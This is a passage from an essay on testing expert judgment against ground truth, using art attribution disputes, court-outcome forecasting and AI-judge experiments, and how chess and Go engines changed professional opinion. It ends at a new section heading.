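In January 2025 the New York company LMI Group announced that a portrait of a fisherman, bought at a garage sale for about $50, was by Van Gogh. The word "Elimar" is painted in a corner. LMI Group's *Lost Vincent van Gogh Painting Discovered* (2025) dates the painting to Van Gogh's stay at the asylum in Saint-Rémy. In a 458-page report, the company argues that the materials are consistent with the nineteenth century and that the lettering resembles Van Gogh's. Signature Science, a laboratory working for the company, found human male DNA in a hair stuck in the surface, and the investigators thought the hair looked red.

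The Van Gogh Museum had rejected the picture on grounds of style in 2019, and rejected it again after considering the report. Hyperallergic's *Garage Sale Portrait Is Not a Van Gogh Original, Museum Says* notes that the first rejection relied on a photograph. LMI Group complained that the museum had spent less than a working day on its findings and hadn't examined the picture, and pointed out that the museum often revises its opinions. Martin Bailey, a Van Gogh specialist, explained why he was also unconvinced in *Was a new Van Gogh really discovered at a garage sale?* (2025). Finestre sull'Arte's *Is there a new Van Gogh out there?* suggests that "Elimar" is the signature of the Danish painter Henning Elimar.

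After the Zacharias case, LMI Group's complaint about photographs deserves some sympathy. But its physical evidence hardly favors Van Gogh over anyone else, because thousands of painters used those materials and many men had red hair. CBS News describes the DNA evidence as inconclusive. Comparing the lettering with signatures on Henning Elimar's documented works could test the Danish explanation.

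Art Recognition caused another dispute in July 2026 over two nearly identical paintings of Saint Francis, in Turin and Philadelphia, that many scholars attribute to Jan van Eyck. Its model put the probability that he had not painted them at 86 percent for one and 91 percent for the other. The Philadelphia museum said it had taken no part in the analysis and couldn't comment, and the Turin museum didn't reply, according to Infobae's *Polémica en torno a dos obras Jan van Eyck* (2026). The Van Eyck specialist Maximiliaan Martens objected that van Eyck's brushstrokes are barely visible even under a microscope, that only about 25 of his paintings are available for training, and that the company had published no peer-reviewed account of its method.

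Popovici answered that she had consulted another specialist, Till-Holger Borchert. According to Newsbomb's *Άνω κάτω τα μουσεία λόγω τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, he thought the results supported scholars who believe that both pictures came from Van Eyck's workshop. If several people worked on a picture, Van Eyck may have painted the saint's face but not the rocks behind him, and a single percentage for the whole picture can't express that.

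### Does a perfect fake look different?

The lead in *Emmaus* shows that Bredius was wrong about who painted it, but he may still have been right to find it beautiful. In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), the philosopher Alfred Lessing argued that exposing the forgery made the picture no less beautiful. He faulted van Meegeren for lacking originality, since he was repeating what Vermeer had achieved three centuries before.

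In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman asked whether a Rembrandt and a perfect-looking copy can differ aesthetically for a viewer who can't yet tell them apart. He thought they could, because knowing that one is a fake gives the viewer reason to think there may be a difference they could learn to see, and changes how they look at both. His example was van Meegeren's forgeries of Vermeer. While experts accepted the fakes as Vermeers, the fakes helped to define how a Vermeer could look. Once the van Meegerens had been separated from the Vermeers, even a layperson could learn to see the difference.

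This argument is persuasive about van Meegeren, because viewers did learn to tell his forgeries from Vermeers, but less so about a copy that nobody will ever be able to distinguish from the original, because training wouldn't help. Goodman also didn't claim that the original must be better. Rembrandt might have copied a weak picture by his teacher and improved it. So a connoisseur who is excellent at identifying painters may still have poor taste, and laboratory tests can check only the first ability. Later dislike of *Emmaus* doesn't count much against Bredius's taste, since viewers now know it is a forgery, and labels change what people enjoy.

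### Choosing which paintings to test

To assess connoisseurs by how their attributions turn out, we need an occasional check that doesn't depend on connoisseurship. Connoisseurs should also record their opinions before they know the result. By 1950 the forger of *Emmaus* had confessed and almost everyone could see that it was a fake, so recognizing it was no longer evidence of skill.

The choice of which paintings to test matters just as much. Suppose a museum has 1,000 attributions, of which 50 are wrong. Its curators send the 40 most suspicious pictures to a laboratory, which finds that 20 are fakes. Half of the tested attributions were wrong, but the experts' real error rate was 5 percent, and 30 mistakes remain undetected. A random sample of 200 pictures would contain about ten mistakes and give a much fairer estimate.

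Even then, laboratory tests would miss some of the ten, since a pupil's painting can pass every test of age. An expert who can spot modern fakes may still be unable to tell Rembrandt from his best student. The museum should also include pictures that experts have rejected. Otherwise nobody will discover mistakes like the one about *Zacharias*, which came to light only because its owners happened to want it restored.

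Newly found documents can help here. If an archivist looking for something else comes across a painter's receipt for a particular altarpiece, the receipt can confirm an attribution as easily as refute it, and nobody chose the altarpiece because it looked suspicious.

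## Predicting court decisions and deciding cases well

A lawyer who predicts how a court will rule usually finds out within months whether she was right. Her forecast has ground truth, even if the ruling itself does not. But forecasting what a court will do is a different task from deciding what it should do, so testing her forecasts does not directly test her judgment about how cases should be decided.

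An immigration court might refuse almost everyone from one country, however strong their claims. A model that predicted all its decisions would be useful to applicants' lawyers, who could warn their clients and start preparing appeals early. But if the government let the model decide the cases, it would refuse the same people, so it would judge as badly as the court does, even though its predictions were perfect.

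A worse forecaster could even be a better judge. Suppose that 100 cases each have two possible outcomes, one of which is correct (as the right-answer thesis implies), and that the court gets 70 cases right. A forecaster that predicted every decision would also get 70 right if it decided the cases itself. A second forecaster that predicted only 80 of the decisions would differ from the court in 20 cases. It would get 90 cases right if the court was wrong in all 20, but only 50 if the court was right in all 20.

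Some lawyers have denied that deciding what the law is differs from predicting what courts will do. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that by "law" he meant prophecies of what the courts will do. He was taking the viewpoint of a "bad man" who only wants to stay out of trouble, and the definition works well for that man or his lawyer. H. L. A. Hart objected that it can't work for a judge, who would have to find out what the law is by predicting her own decision. When federal judges in the United States apply a state's law on a point that the state's highest court hasn't settled, they do try to predict what that court would say, but that court has no higher court on state law to predict.

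*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) asks whether a set of rules could describe how judges already decide. It treats as a separate question whether simple rules would do better than the judges' discretion.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Before each argument in the Supreme Court's 2002 term, the law professors Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim and the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn collected forecasts from legal experts and from a statistical model. The experts, mostly professors, predicted cases in their own fields. The model used only six facts about each case, including its subject, the circuit it came from, and whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. In 2004 they reported that the model had correctly predicted 75 percent of the outcomes and the experts 59 percent. The experts did about as well as the model at predicting individual justices'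 votes.

The model contained no legal arguments. For Sandra Day O'Connor, it first checked whether the lower court's decision was liberal, and if so it predicted that she would vote to reverse. That prediction was likely to be right, but O'Connor could hardly have written in an opinion that she was reversing a decision because it was liberal. The experts' low score is also poor evidence about their legal judgment, because an expert who worked out the best reading of a statute but wrongly expected the Court to adopt it lost a point.

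The 2002 model relied on the same nine justices having sat together since 1994. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) built one that could handle changes in the Court's membership. According to Digital Trends, it correctly predicted 70.2 percent of the Court's 28,000 decisions between 1816 and 2015, and 71.9 percent of the justices' 240,000 votes. Since the modern Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, anyone can do fairly well by always predicting reversal. Katz and his colleagues found that, over the past century, their model beat the best simple strategy of this kind by nearly 5 percent, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than the 70 percent figure suggests.

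### Documents written after the decision

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and his colleagues reported that their software had predicted the outcome correctly in 79 percent of 584 cases. The court had found a violation in half of the 584.

The software's input was parts of the Court's published judgments, which were written after the decisions had been made. Judges describe the facts in a judgment to explain the result. A judge who has found a prison cell inhumane has good reason to describe the damp and overcrowding at length, while one who has rejected the complaint may mention them only briefly.

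In 2020, Masha Medvedeva and her colleagues reported that their software predicted court decisions correctly about 75 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 percent when it was trained on older cases and tested on later ones. A version given only the judges' surnames was right 65 percent of the time, although it had no information about what happened to the applicants and so could not assess their claims.

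In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues tried predicting from documents written before the judgments, and performance dropped. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that these documents may also have lacked facts that the court later relied on. Their study used 33,158 claims decided by the UK Employment Tribunal. The case summaries were meant to omit outcomes, but expert readers found language that revealed the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims. Some clues were as subtle as "respondents failed to", which a judge would write only after weighing the evidence. A model that saw only 200 such three-word phrases still predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the summaries.

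When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained their model, it lost very little accuracy. They concluded that judgments remain useful for prediction if researchers check them for such clues. This may be too optimistic, because many other clues may have stayed in the text. An AI model had selected the phrases, and a law professor who classified a sample of 30 agreed with it only 53 percent of the time.

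### Language models as forecasters

Forecasters of the US Supreme Court can avoid this problem, because the parties file their briefs and argue in public before the justices decide. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of the Court's filings, oral arguments and decisions. In the term that began in October 2024, it correctly predicted 74 percent of the votes and 82 percent of the cases. Human forecasters in the leading contest correctly predicted 80 percent of the votes and 76 percent of the cases. They did better than the model on votes but worse on cases, so more of their mistakes must have fallen in cases where a vote or two decided the outcome. Stiglitz advises caution about the model's lead on cases, which amounts to only three or four of the roughly sixty the Court hears each term.

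The model learned, for example, that Clarence Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Sonia Sotomayor criticizes the respondent (the party defending the lower court's decision) at oral argument. Her criticism may be strong evidence of how Thomas will vote without being a reason for him to vote that way. The model also correctly predicted 90 percent of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial decisions. Many of these would be hard cases in Dworkin's sense, but they are easy to predict because the justices divide along familiar lines.

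General-purpose chatbots seem to rely heavily on the Court's ideological lines. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 about every case argued in the following term. The models predicted some things surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment and little from analyzing the case. They predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court then resolved on narrow technical grounds. These cases are a better test of legal skill than the overall score, because a forecaster who understood the technical arguments would have had an advantage in them.

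Forecasts can also help compare judges with one another. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training a separate model on each judge's past decisions, then giving all the models the same case. The study used simulated judges because recruiting real ones had proved impractical. It notes that judges tend to be offended by the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

### The war crimes appeal

Two legal scholars did persuade real judges to take part in such a test. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), 32 US federal judges each spent 55 minutes deciding an appeal based on a real case from an international war crimes tribunal. Spamann and Kloehn varied two things:

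- whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal issue;
- whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision or counted against it.

Each combination of precedent and defendant went to a different group of judges, so the researchers could separate their effects. Law professors who heard about the experiment expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. But the precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one, according to a summary in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017). In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

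The precedent was weak, so a judge who gave it little weight wasn't necessarily ignoring the law. The influence of the defendant's character is harder to defend, because none of the judges offered it as a reason. But each group had only about eight judges, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Eric Posner, the law professor who had ChatGPT grade his contracts exam, and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025) reports that the precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, the opposite of the result for the judges (31 by the paper's count). GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran call this way of deciding *formalist*, meaning that the decision-maker applies the legal rules and sets other considerations aside.

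Changing the prompt made little difference. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Posner and Saran had an AI model draft, mentions that they told GPT-4o to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. GPT-4o still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant. In this case, it followed precedent faithfully but predicted judges poorly, the reverse of the model that perfectly predicts a biased court.

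Posner suggested an explanation in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. AI models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which don't reveal everything that influenced the judges. The war crimes experiment supports him, since nobody reading the judges' reasons would have guessed that sympathy mattered. Stiglitz's model learned from the justices' votes as well as their explanations, which may partly explain why it forecasts the votes better.

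### The car accident

Daniel Klerman and Spamann ran a larger experiment with 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. The case involved Kansas and Nebraska, only one of which capped damages, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some were asked to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others were asked to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Lawyers call this kind of flexible test a *standard*.

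In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They also varied which party was more sympathetic and found no sign that this mattered. Sympathy had a large effect in the experiment with 32 judges but no detectable effect in this one, which had nearly twice as many, so it is risky to say that sympathy sways judges in general.

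Posner and Saran gave the accident case to newer models in a follow-up paper, "Silicon Formalism". GPT-5 followed the governing law in every trial, compared with 52 percent for the 61 judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

The judges' 52 percent could come from steady habits as well as from chance. If the law called for the cap in half of their cases, judges who always awarded full compensation would match the law half the time. Judges who always applied the law of the place of the accident would also score about 50 percent if they were right under Wyoming's rule and wrong under South Dakota's standard. There were signs of both habits. Klerman and Spamann noted in a 2021 version of *Law Matters* that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. According to their *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), judges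 who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead.

### Mistakes or good judgment?

Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done, but they admitted that some departures might be legitimate. Judges have some discretion when they apply a standard, and they may use that discretion to reach a result that a simple reading would not suggest.

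If the departures were errors, the results are embarrassing for the judges. A legislature had limited damages, and federal judges had no authority to ignore the limit out of sympathy for accident victims. An injured driver's compensation would also depend largely on which judge heard the case.

*Judge AI* read the war crimes experiment the opposite way, arguing that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength" because they can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, picked out this passage as one of the paper's main points. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, as the murdering heir in *Riggs* showed, so a legal system probably needs judges who will sometimes depart from the rules in this way.

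It doesn't follow that these judges were correcting a harsh rule. If they were, we would expect them to depart from it mainly where it was harsh. The judges who awarded full compensation despite the cap fit this description, but the ones who applied the place-of-accident rule in South Dakota don't, since they replaced a flexible test with a more rigid one. Spamann and Klerman also found the judges' decisions less predictable than they had expected, even under seemingly clear rules. Judges who decided the same version of the case differently can't all have decided it justly, unless either result was just.

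A researcher could learn more by showing each judge the rule she departed from and asking her to explain. A judge who says she misread the rule made a mistake by her own standards. If she says the cap would have been unjust in this case, the researcher can ask whether she would also ignore it for a less likable plaintiff.

### The comparison with law students

Another of Posner's reasons for doubting AI judges is that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his lecture. If experience teaches judges when to relax the rules, a model that decides like a student presumably lacks something that experienced judges have.

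The argument assumes that experienced judges are better than students at this task, which the experiment was supposed to help find out. Judges are surely better at running a trial or noticing that a witness is lying, but neither skill was useful for deciding an appeal on paper. Many experienced drivers roll through stop signs where new drivers tend to stop completely. We'd rather have an experienced driver on an icy road, but that doesn't make it wise to roll through stop signs. Posner and Saran acknowledge the assumption when they write that the comparison suggests a serious limitation in GPT-4o if we accept that judges are generally better at their job than students.

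The likeness would be stronger evidence if we knew how students changed as they gained experience. Researchers could give the same appeals to students, new judges and judges with twenty years on the bench, then have other lawyers assess the reasoning without knowing who wrote it. If the lawyers preferred the experienced judges' departures from the rules to the students' adherence to them, that would give Posner's argument support it now lacks.

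### Law against justice

The two experiments each used one case. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more broadly, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions on short written scenarios. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges.

Unlike the human participants, the models did not balance law against justice. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring the models to give reasons or supplying them with precedents had little effect. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what judges would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people.

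These results complicate the view that AI models are natural formalists. Their formalism depended partly on the instructions, since the same models could set the rules aside completely when asked. They seemed to lack the habit of giving both the rules and fairness some weight in one decision. It is unclear whether this is a defect, because a person who is told to follow the law and still lets her sense of fairness affect the result may be wise or may be bad at following instructions.

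Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, treats a similar pattern as a sign of accuracy. Its test was how far sentences fell from the judges' average, and every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that any model that passes this test is closer to any plausible ground truth.

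That doesn't follow. Suppose four judges sentence the same burglar to 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, and a model chooses 5.5. The judges' average is 5 years, so the model is half a year away from it, while the judges are 2 years away on average. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the model is wrong by 3.5 years and the judges by an average of 3. As with Condorcet's juries, averaging doesn't correct an error that the judges tend to share.

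### One set of answers, two rankings

The accident case shows how far a ranking based on the same data can depend on the grader's theory of how judges should decide cases. Someone who thinks judges should apply the law as written would give GPT-5 100 percent and the judges 52. Someone who thinks the cap is so unjust that every plaintiff should receive full compensation would mark GPT-5 wrong whenever it applied the cap, giving it 50 percent if it did so half the time. The judges would probably score higher than that, because Spamann and Klerman detected some bias among the judges in favor of plaintiffs.

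Few people hold the second view, but many want judges to follow the rules except where the result would be really unfair. They need to know why each judge departed from the law, which the percentages don't show. Posner and Saran concluded that whether AI could replace judges may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that have "stumped scholars for centuries."

Some people will also care who decides, however good the decision is. Posner said that if a case could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it." This is a reason to keep human judges even if they decide no better than a machine.

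### When a good forecast is evidence of good judgment

We can learn more about a forecaster's judgment from her record when the court decides well. If the court gets 95 of 100 cases right, a forecaster who predicts 95 of its decisions must have picked the right outcome in at least 90. If the court gets only 70 right, she might have picked the right outcome in as few as 65. So an assessor first needs evidence of how well the court decides, such as its record on clear cases or how often comparable judges disagree.

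The forecaster should work only from material that existed before the decision. A language model should predict only cases decided after its training ended, since its training data may otherwise include the result. The assessor should also withhold information that helps predict how judges will rule but has no bearing on the case, such as their names or the presidents who appointed them. She can then strengthen or weaken an applicant's evidence, or change only the applicant's nationality, and see which edits alter the forecast.

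Most of all, she should look at cases where the law conflicts with the judges' inclinations. A conservative court may rule for an unpopular defendant because the wording of a statute all but requires it. A forecaster who predicts this has probably understood the statute, since only counting Republican and Democratic appointees would give the wrong answer.

Finally, somebody should examine the cases where the forecaster and the court disagree. Experienced lawyers could read the arguments for both outcomes without knowing which one the court chose. If they regularly preferred the forecaster's outcome, its wrong predictions would be evidence that it decides cases well.

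## How chess and Go engines changed expert opinion

Lawyers who reread a disputed case can only add their own opinions to the court's. Until recently, chess and Go players had a similar problem when judging individual moves, although nobody disputed the result of a game. Then programs called engines became much stronger than any human, and players had to reconsider what they had taught for generations.

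In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. The result depends on the whole game, so a player can win despite several bad moves. If an opening move lowers a player's chance of winning from 50 to 48 percent, detecting the drop reliably would take about 10,000 games with the move and 10,000 without it, between equally strong players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) had only 118,348 human games to draw on from more than four centuries.

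Before strong engines existed, Go players relied on proverbs, teachers and a trained sense of style. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized a popular move with a respectable win rate. Beheim recounts that professionals soon stopped playing it. Go Seigen may have been right despite the win rate, which depends partly on who plays the move, but his colleagues seem to have relied largely on his reputation.

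Go players had some ways of checking a judgment. DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* describes *tewari* analysis, in which a player imagines the same stones being played in a different order. If the new order contains an obvious mistake, the original sequence was probably inefficient too. This works much like Hume's method of correcting a reader, and both methods still depend on somebody recognizing the mistake.

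### Move 37 and the forbidden corner

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, which players conventionally thought would give Lee too much territory along the side. The commentators were astonished. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. Lee had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but DeepMind quotes him as saying that the move changed his mind.

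AlphaGo won the game, but the win is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo might have won without it. AlphaGo also lost the fourth game after misjudging a position, and Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* notes that modern engines show flaws in moves by the version that beat Fan Hui.

Players had better evidence about a move in the corner of the board. When one player has a stone on the 4-4 point (four lines from each edge), the opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point. The invader takes the corner, and the defender gets a wall of stones facing the center. Teachers said the wall was worth more than the corner early in the game. According to *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of the textbook sequence, which strengthen the wall. Its corner was slightly less secure, but the defender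 gained much less.

Michael Redmond, a professional Go player, told the American Go Association that AlphaGo had shocked his colleagues by invading early in two games of a 60-game series. In a later series of 50 games, it did so about 40 times. Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'* describes the embarrassment of teachers who had forbidden the move. The strategy blog Resigning in Sente (2021) reports that the old follow-up to the invasion had largely disappeared from high-level openings by then.

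The professionals had been right that the textbook sequence was bad for the invader, but they wrongly blamed the invasion itself. The invader could avoid the bad result by stopping the sequence earlier.

In the long run, the engines seem to have confirmed much of what players already believed. Beheim found that the mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level and no new family of openings appeared. The experiments of the 1930s had changed opening play more. Later engines learned Go without studying human games and still settled on openings that professionals recognized, which is good evidence that the human tradition wasn't just fashion.

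### AlphaZero's pawns

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* uses entropy to compare the variety of its first moves with that of five centuries of human games. AlphaZero began at 4.32 bits, equivalent to choosing equally among all 20 legal first moves, and narrowed to 2.86 bits, or about seven moves. Recorded human play became more varied, rising from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits, or about four moves, by the end of the twentieth century.

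AlphaZero also often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board, which beginners' books discourage because it takes time away from developing the pieces. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analyzed these advances in their 2019 book *Game Changer*, and many grandmasters now push such pawns more readily. But *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) described as preliminary the evidence that humans had adopted AlphaZero's ideas.

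Chess players could also change their opinion of an opening without AlphaZero. In the 2000 world championship, Vladimir Kramnik revived the neglected Berlin Defense, and Garry Kasparov drew all four games against it. Four draws prove little by themselves, but they persuaded other grandmasters to try the defense, whose games provided more evidence.

### Endgames with exact answers

In some chess endings, players no longer need an opinion. A *tablebase* is a database that gives the result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming perfect play. A program builds it backwards:

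1. List every checkmate as a loss for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a won position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and have overturned some textbook verdicts. From 1851, books taught that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops with a certain defensive formation. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops usually win anyway, though it can take them 66 moves.

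Endgame tablebases showed that some wins take more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but the rules let a player claim a draw after fifty such moves. Chess authorities extended the limit for certain endings and later restored it, so a position can be a win in the tablebase but a draw in a tournament. The exact answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment once people have agreed on the rules.

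Nobody has solved the whole of chess or Go. Outside the chess endgames solved in tablebases, an engine's evaluation only estimates who will win, so it is a proxy for ground truth, though a very good one.

### Did professionals get better?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used this proxy to grade 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and asked KataGo, a superhuman engine, for its own choice in the same position. They scored each human move as

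quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

If KataGo's move gave a 52 percent chance of winning and the player's gave 49 percent, the player scored 97.

The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

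To test whether players had simply memorized the engines' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed the improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. These are good tests for rote copying, but a player who has learned an engine's style will also tend to choose moves it rates highly when she misses its top choice. The study therefore can't fully separate better play from play that is more like KataGo's.

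*Matilda* (2026), a newer study, found no clear change on a related measure. It started with a model that predicts human moves and tested whether adding an engine's search improved the predictions. For professionals, the search improved them by 1.82 percent in 2014–15 and 2.22 percent in 2025, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. For amateurs, it made almost no difference. Professionals were evidently already finding moves that a search would rate highly before AlphaGo arrived. This doesn't contradict the rise in quality, because the study measured how well search predicts a player's choice, not how serious each mistake was.

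In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call tension, or how much the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. Professionals' games had more tension after 2016, which made them more like engines' games. But the rise began after 2008, when engines were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it. More tension doesn't necessarily mean better play, since random moves produced more of it than professionals did for most of the game.

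### Teaching grandmasters

Teaching experts is a more direct way to find out whether they can learn from an engine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that distinguished its chosen plans from inferior ones. They kept only patterns that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve and seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

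Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its final square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the opponent's king enough to justify a queen sacrifice later.

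The grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight patterns, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and concede that the lesson may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied other surprising moves would help test that. Schut and colleagues also report in the preprint that grandmasters often wrote down AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so the scores may understate how often they saw it.

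### Ranking past champions

Engines can also compare players who never met. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty to examine world championship games. They calculated how much worse each move was than Crafty's choice and averaged these losses for each champion. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss.

Critics objected that this rewards playing like Crafty, which was weaker than some of the champions it was grading. A stronger engine reduces that problem but not two others. Capablanca liked simple positions, where it is easier to avoid mistakes, so Guid and Bratko also tried to adjust for difficulty. And Mikhail Tal, champion in 1960, made sacrifices that an engine can refute but his opponents often could not in the time they had. A low score for those sacrifices correctly reflects that they were unsound, but it understates how good Tal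 was at beating people.

In 2017 the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot graded about 26,000 games by world champions using Stockfish, an engine much stronger than any of them, and Magnus Carlsen came first. Carlsen grew up studying with engines, an advantage Capablanca never had. The best answer to critics of such rankings is to check whether engine scores predict who wins when two players meet, because the results of games don't depend on how the engine evaluates moves.

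### Why the experts were right to defer

Players accepted the engines' advice although the engines gave no arguments for it. They had mainly one of Goldman's five sources of evidence, the engines' track record, but that record was extraordinary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that newer models can explain their choices in English.

The engines' victories counted for so much because everyone agreed on the aim. Go Seigen and AlphaGo both played to win under the same rules. Beheim notes that engines don't account for elegance, excitement or fatigue, so their victories give us no reason to defer to them about which games are beautiful. A professional can accept that the early corner invasion is strong and still find it ugly.

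Results also came quickly and often. Around New Year 2017, a version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. If the two sides had been equally strong, the chance of that was less than one in a billion billion. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and Beheim reports that no human Go player has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

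Finally, players could test the advice by following it. Baker and Fan mention that the Korean professional Kim Jiseok tried one of AlphaGo's variations in a tournament and won. One win is weak evidence, but if players who study with engines keep beating rivals who used to be their equals, even a spectator who can't follow the moves has reason to think the advice works.

The engines' record doesn't certify every judgment they make, since researchers have found ways to exploit weaknesses in superhuman Go programs.

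### What is missing in law and taste

Appellate judges don't fully agree on what they are trying to achieve. In Riggs v. Palmer, where an heir had murdered his grandfather, Judge Earl wanted to carry out the purpose of the law on wills, while Judge Gray wanted to keep to its wording. Even if they had agreed on the aim, they would have had no independent measure of who had achieved it. A program can learn chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who won, but no such rule determines which decision in Riggs was right. Lawyers can test advice about advocacy by whether it wins cases, but that only shows what persuades judges, not whether they decided correctly.

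Some legal decisions are more like a game. A judge who grants bail soon learns whether the defendant returns for trial, and most people agree that this matters. But she never learns whether the people she kept in jail would have returned, and she still has to weigh their liberty against the risk of releasing them.

Matters of taste can be tested quickly, since a reader may know by the end of the evening whether she enjoyed a novel. But readers want different things from novels, and reading one can change a reader's taste, as it might for Levinson's man who tries Henry James again. Studying with AlphaGo also changes a player's taste, but players still count territory the same way at the end of the game.

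Connoisseurs who attribute paintings agree on what they are trying to find out, and there is a correct answer, but they learn it rarely and late. A connoisseur may wait decades for a laboratory result on a single picture, whereas an engine can play thousands of games in a day.

### When winning is evidence of good judgment

A winning record should come from many games under the same rules, against varied opponents, including some who are looking for weaknesses. To assess a move, researchers should have equally strong engines play many games from the position after it and many from the position after the main alternative. This removes the problem with Go Seigen's verdict, where nobody knew how much of the move's win rate was due to the people who played it. Researchers should then repeat the test with differently built engines, in case the first ones share a blind spot.

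An engine's best move may lead to a position that only an engine can handle, so anyone giving the advice to human players should also check that those players win with it. Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates rise through the late middle of balanced games as fights accumulate, while the tournament engines' error rates stay low.

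## Testing the same methods on the moral judgment of AI systems

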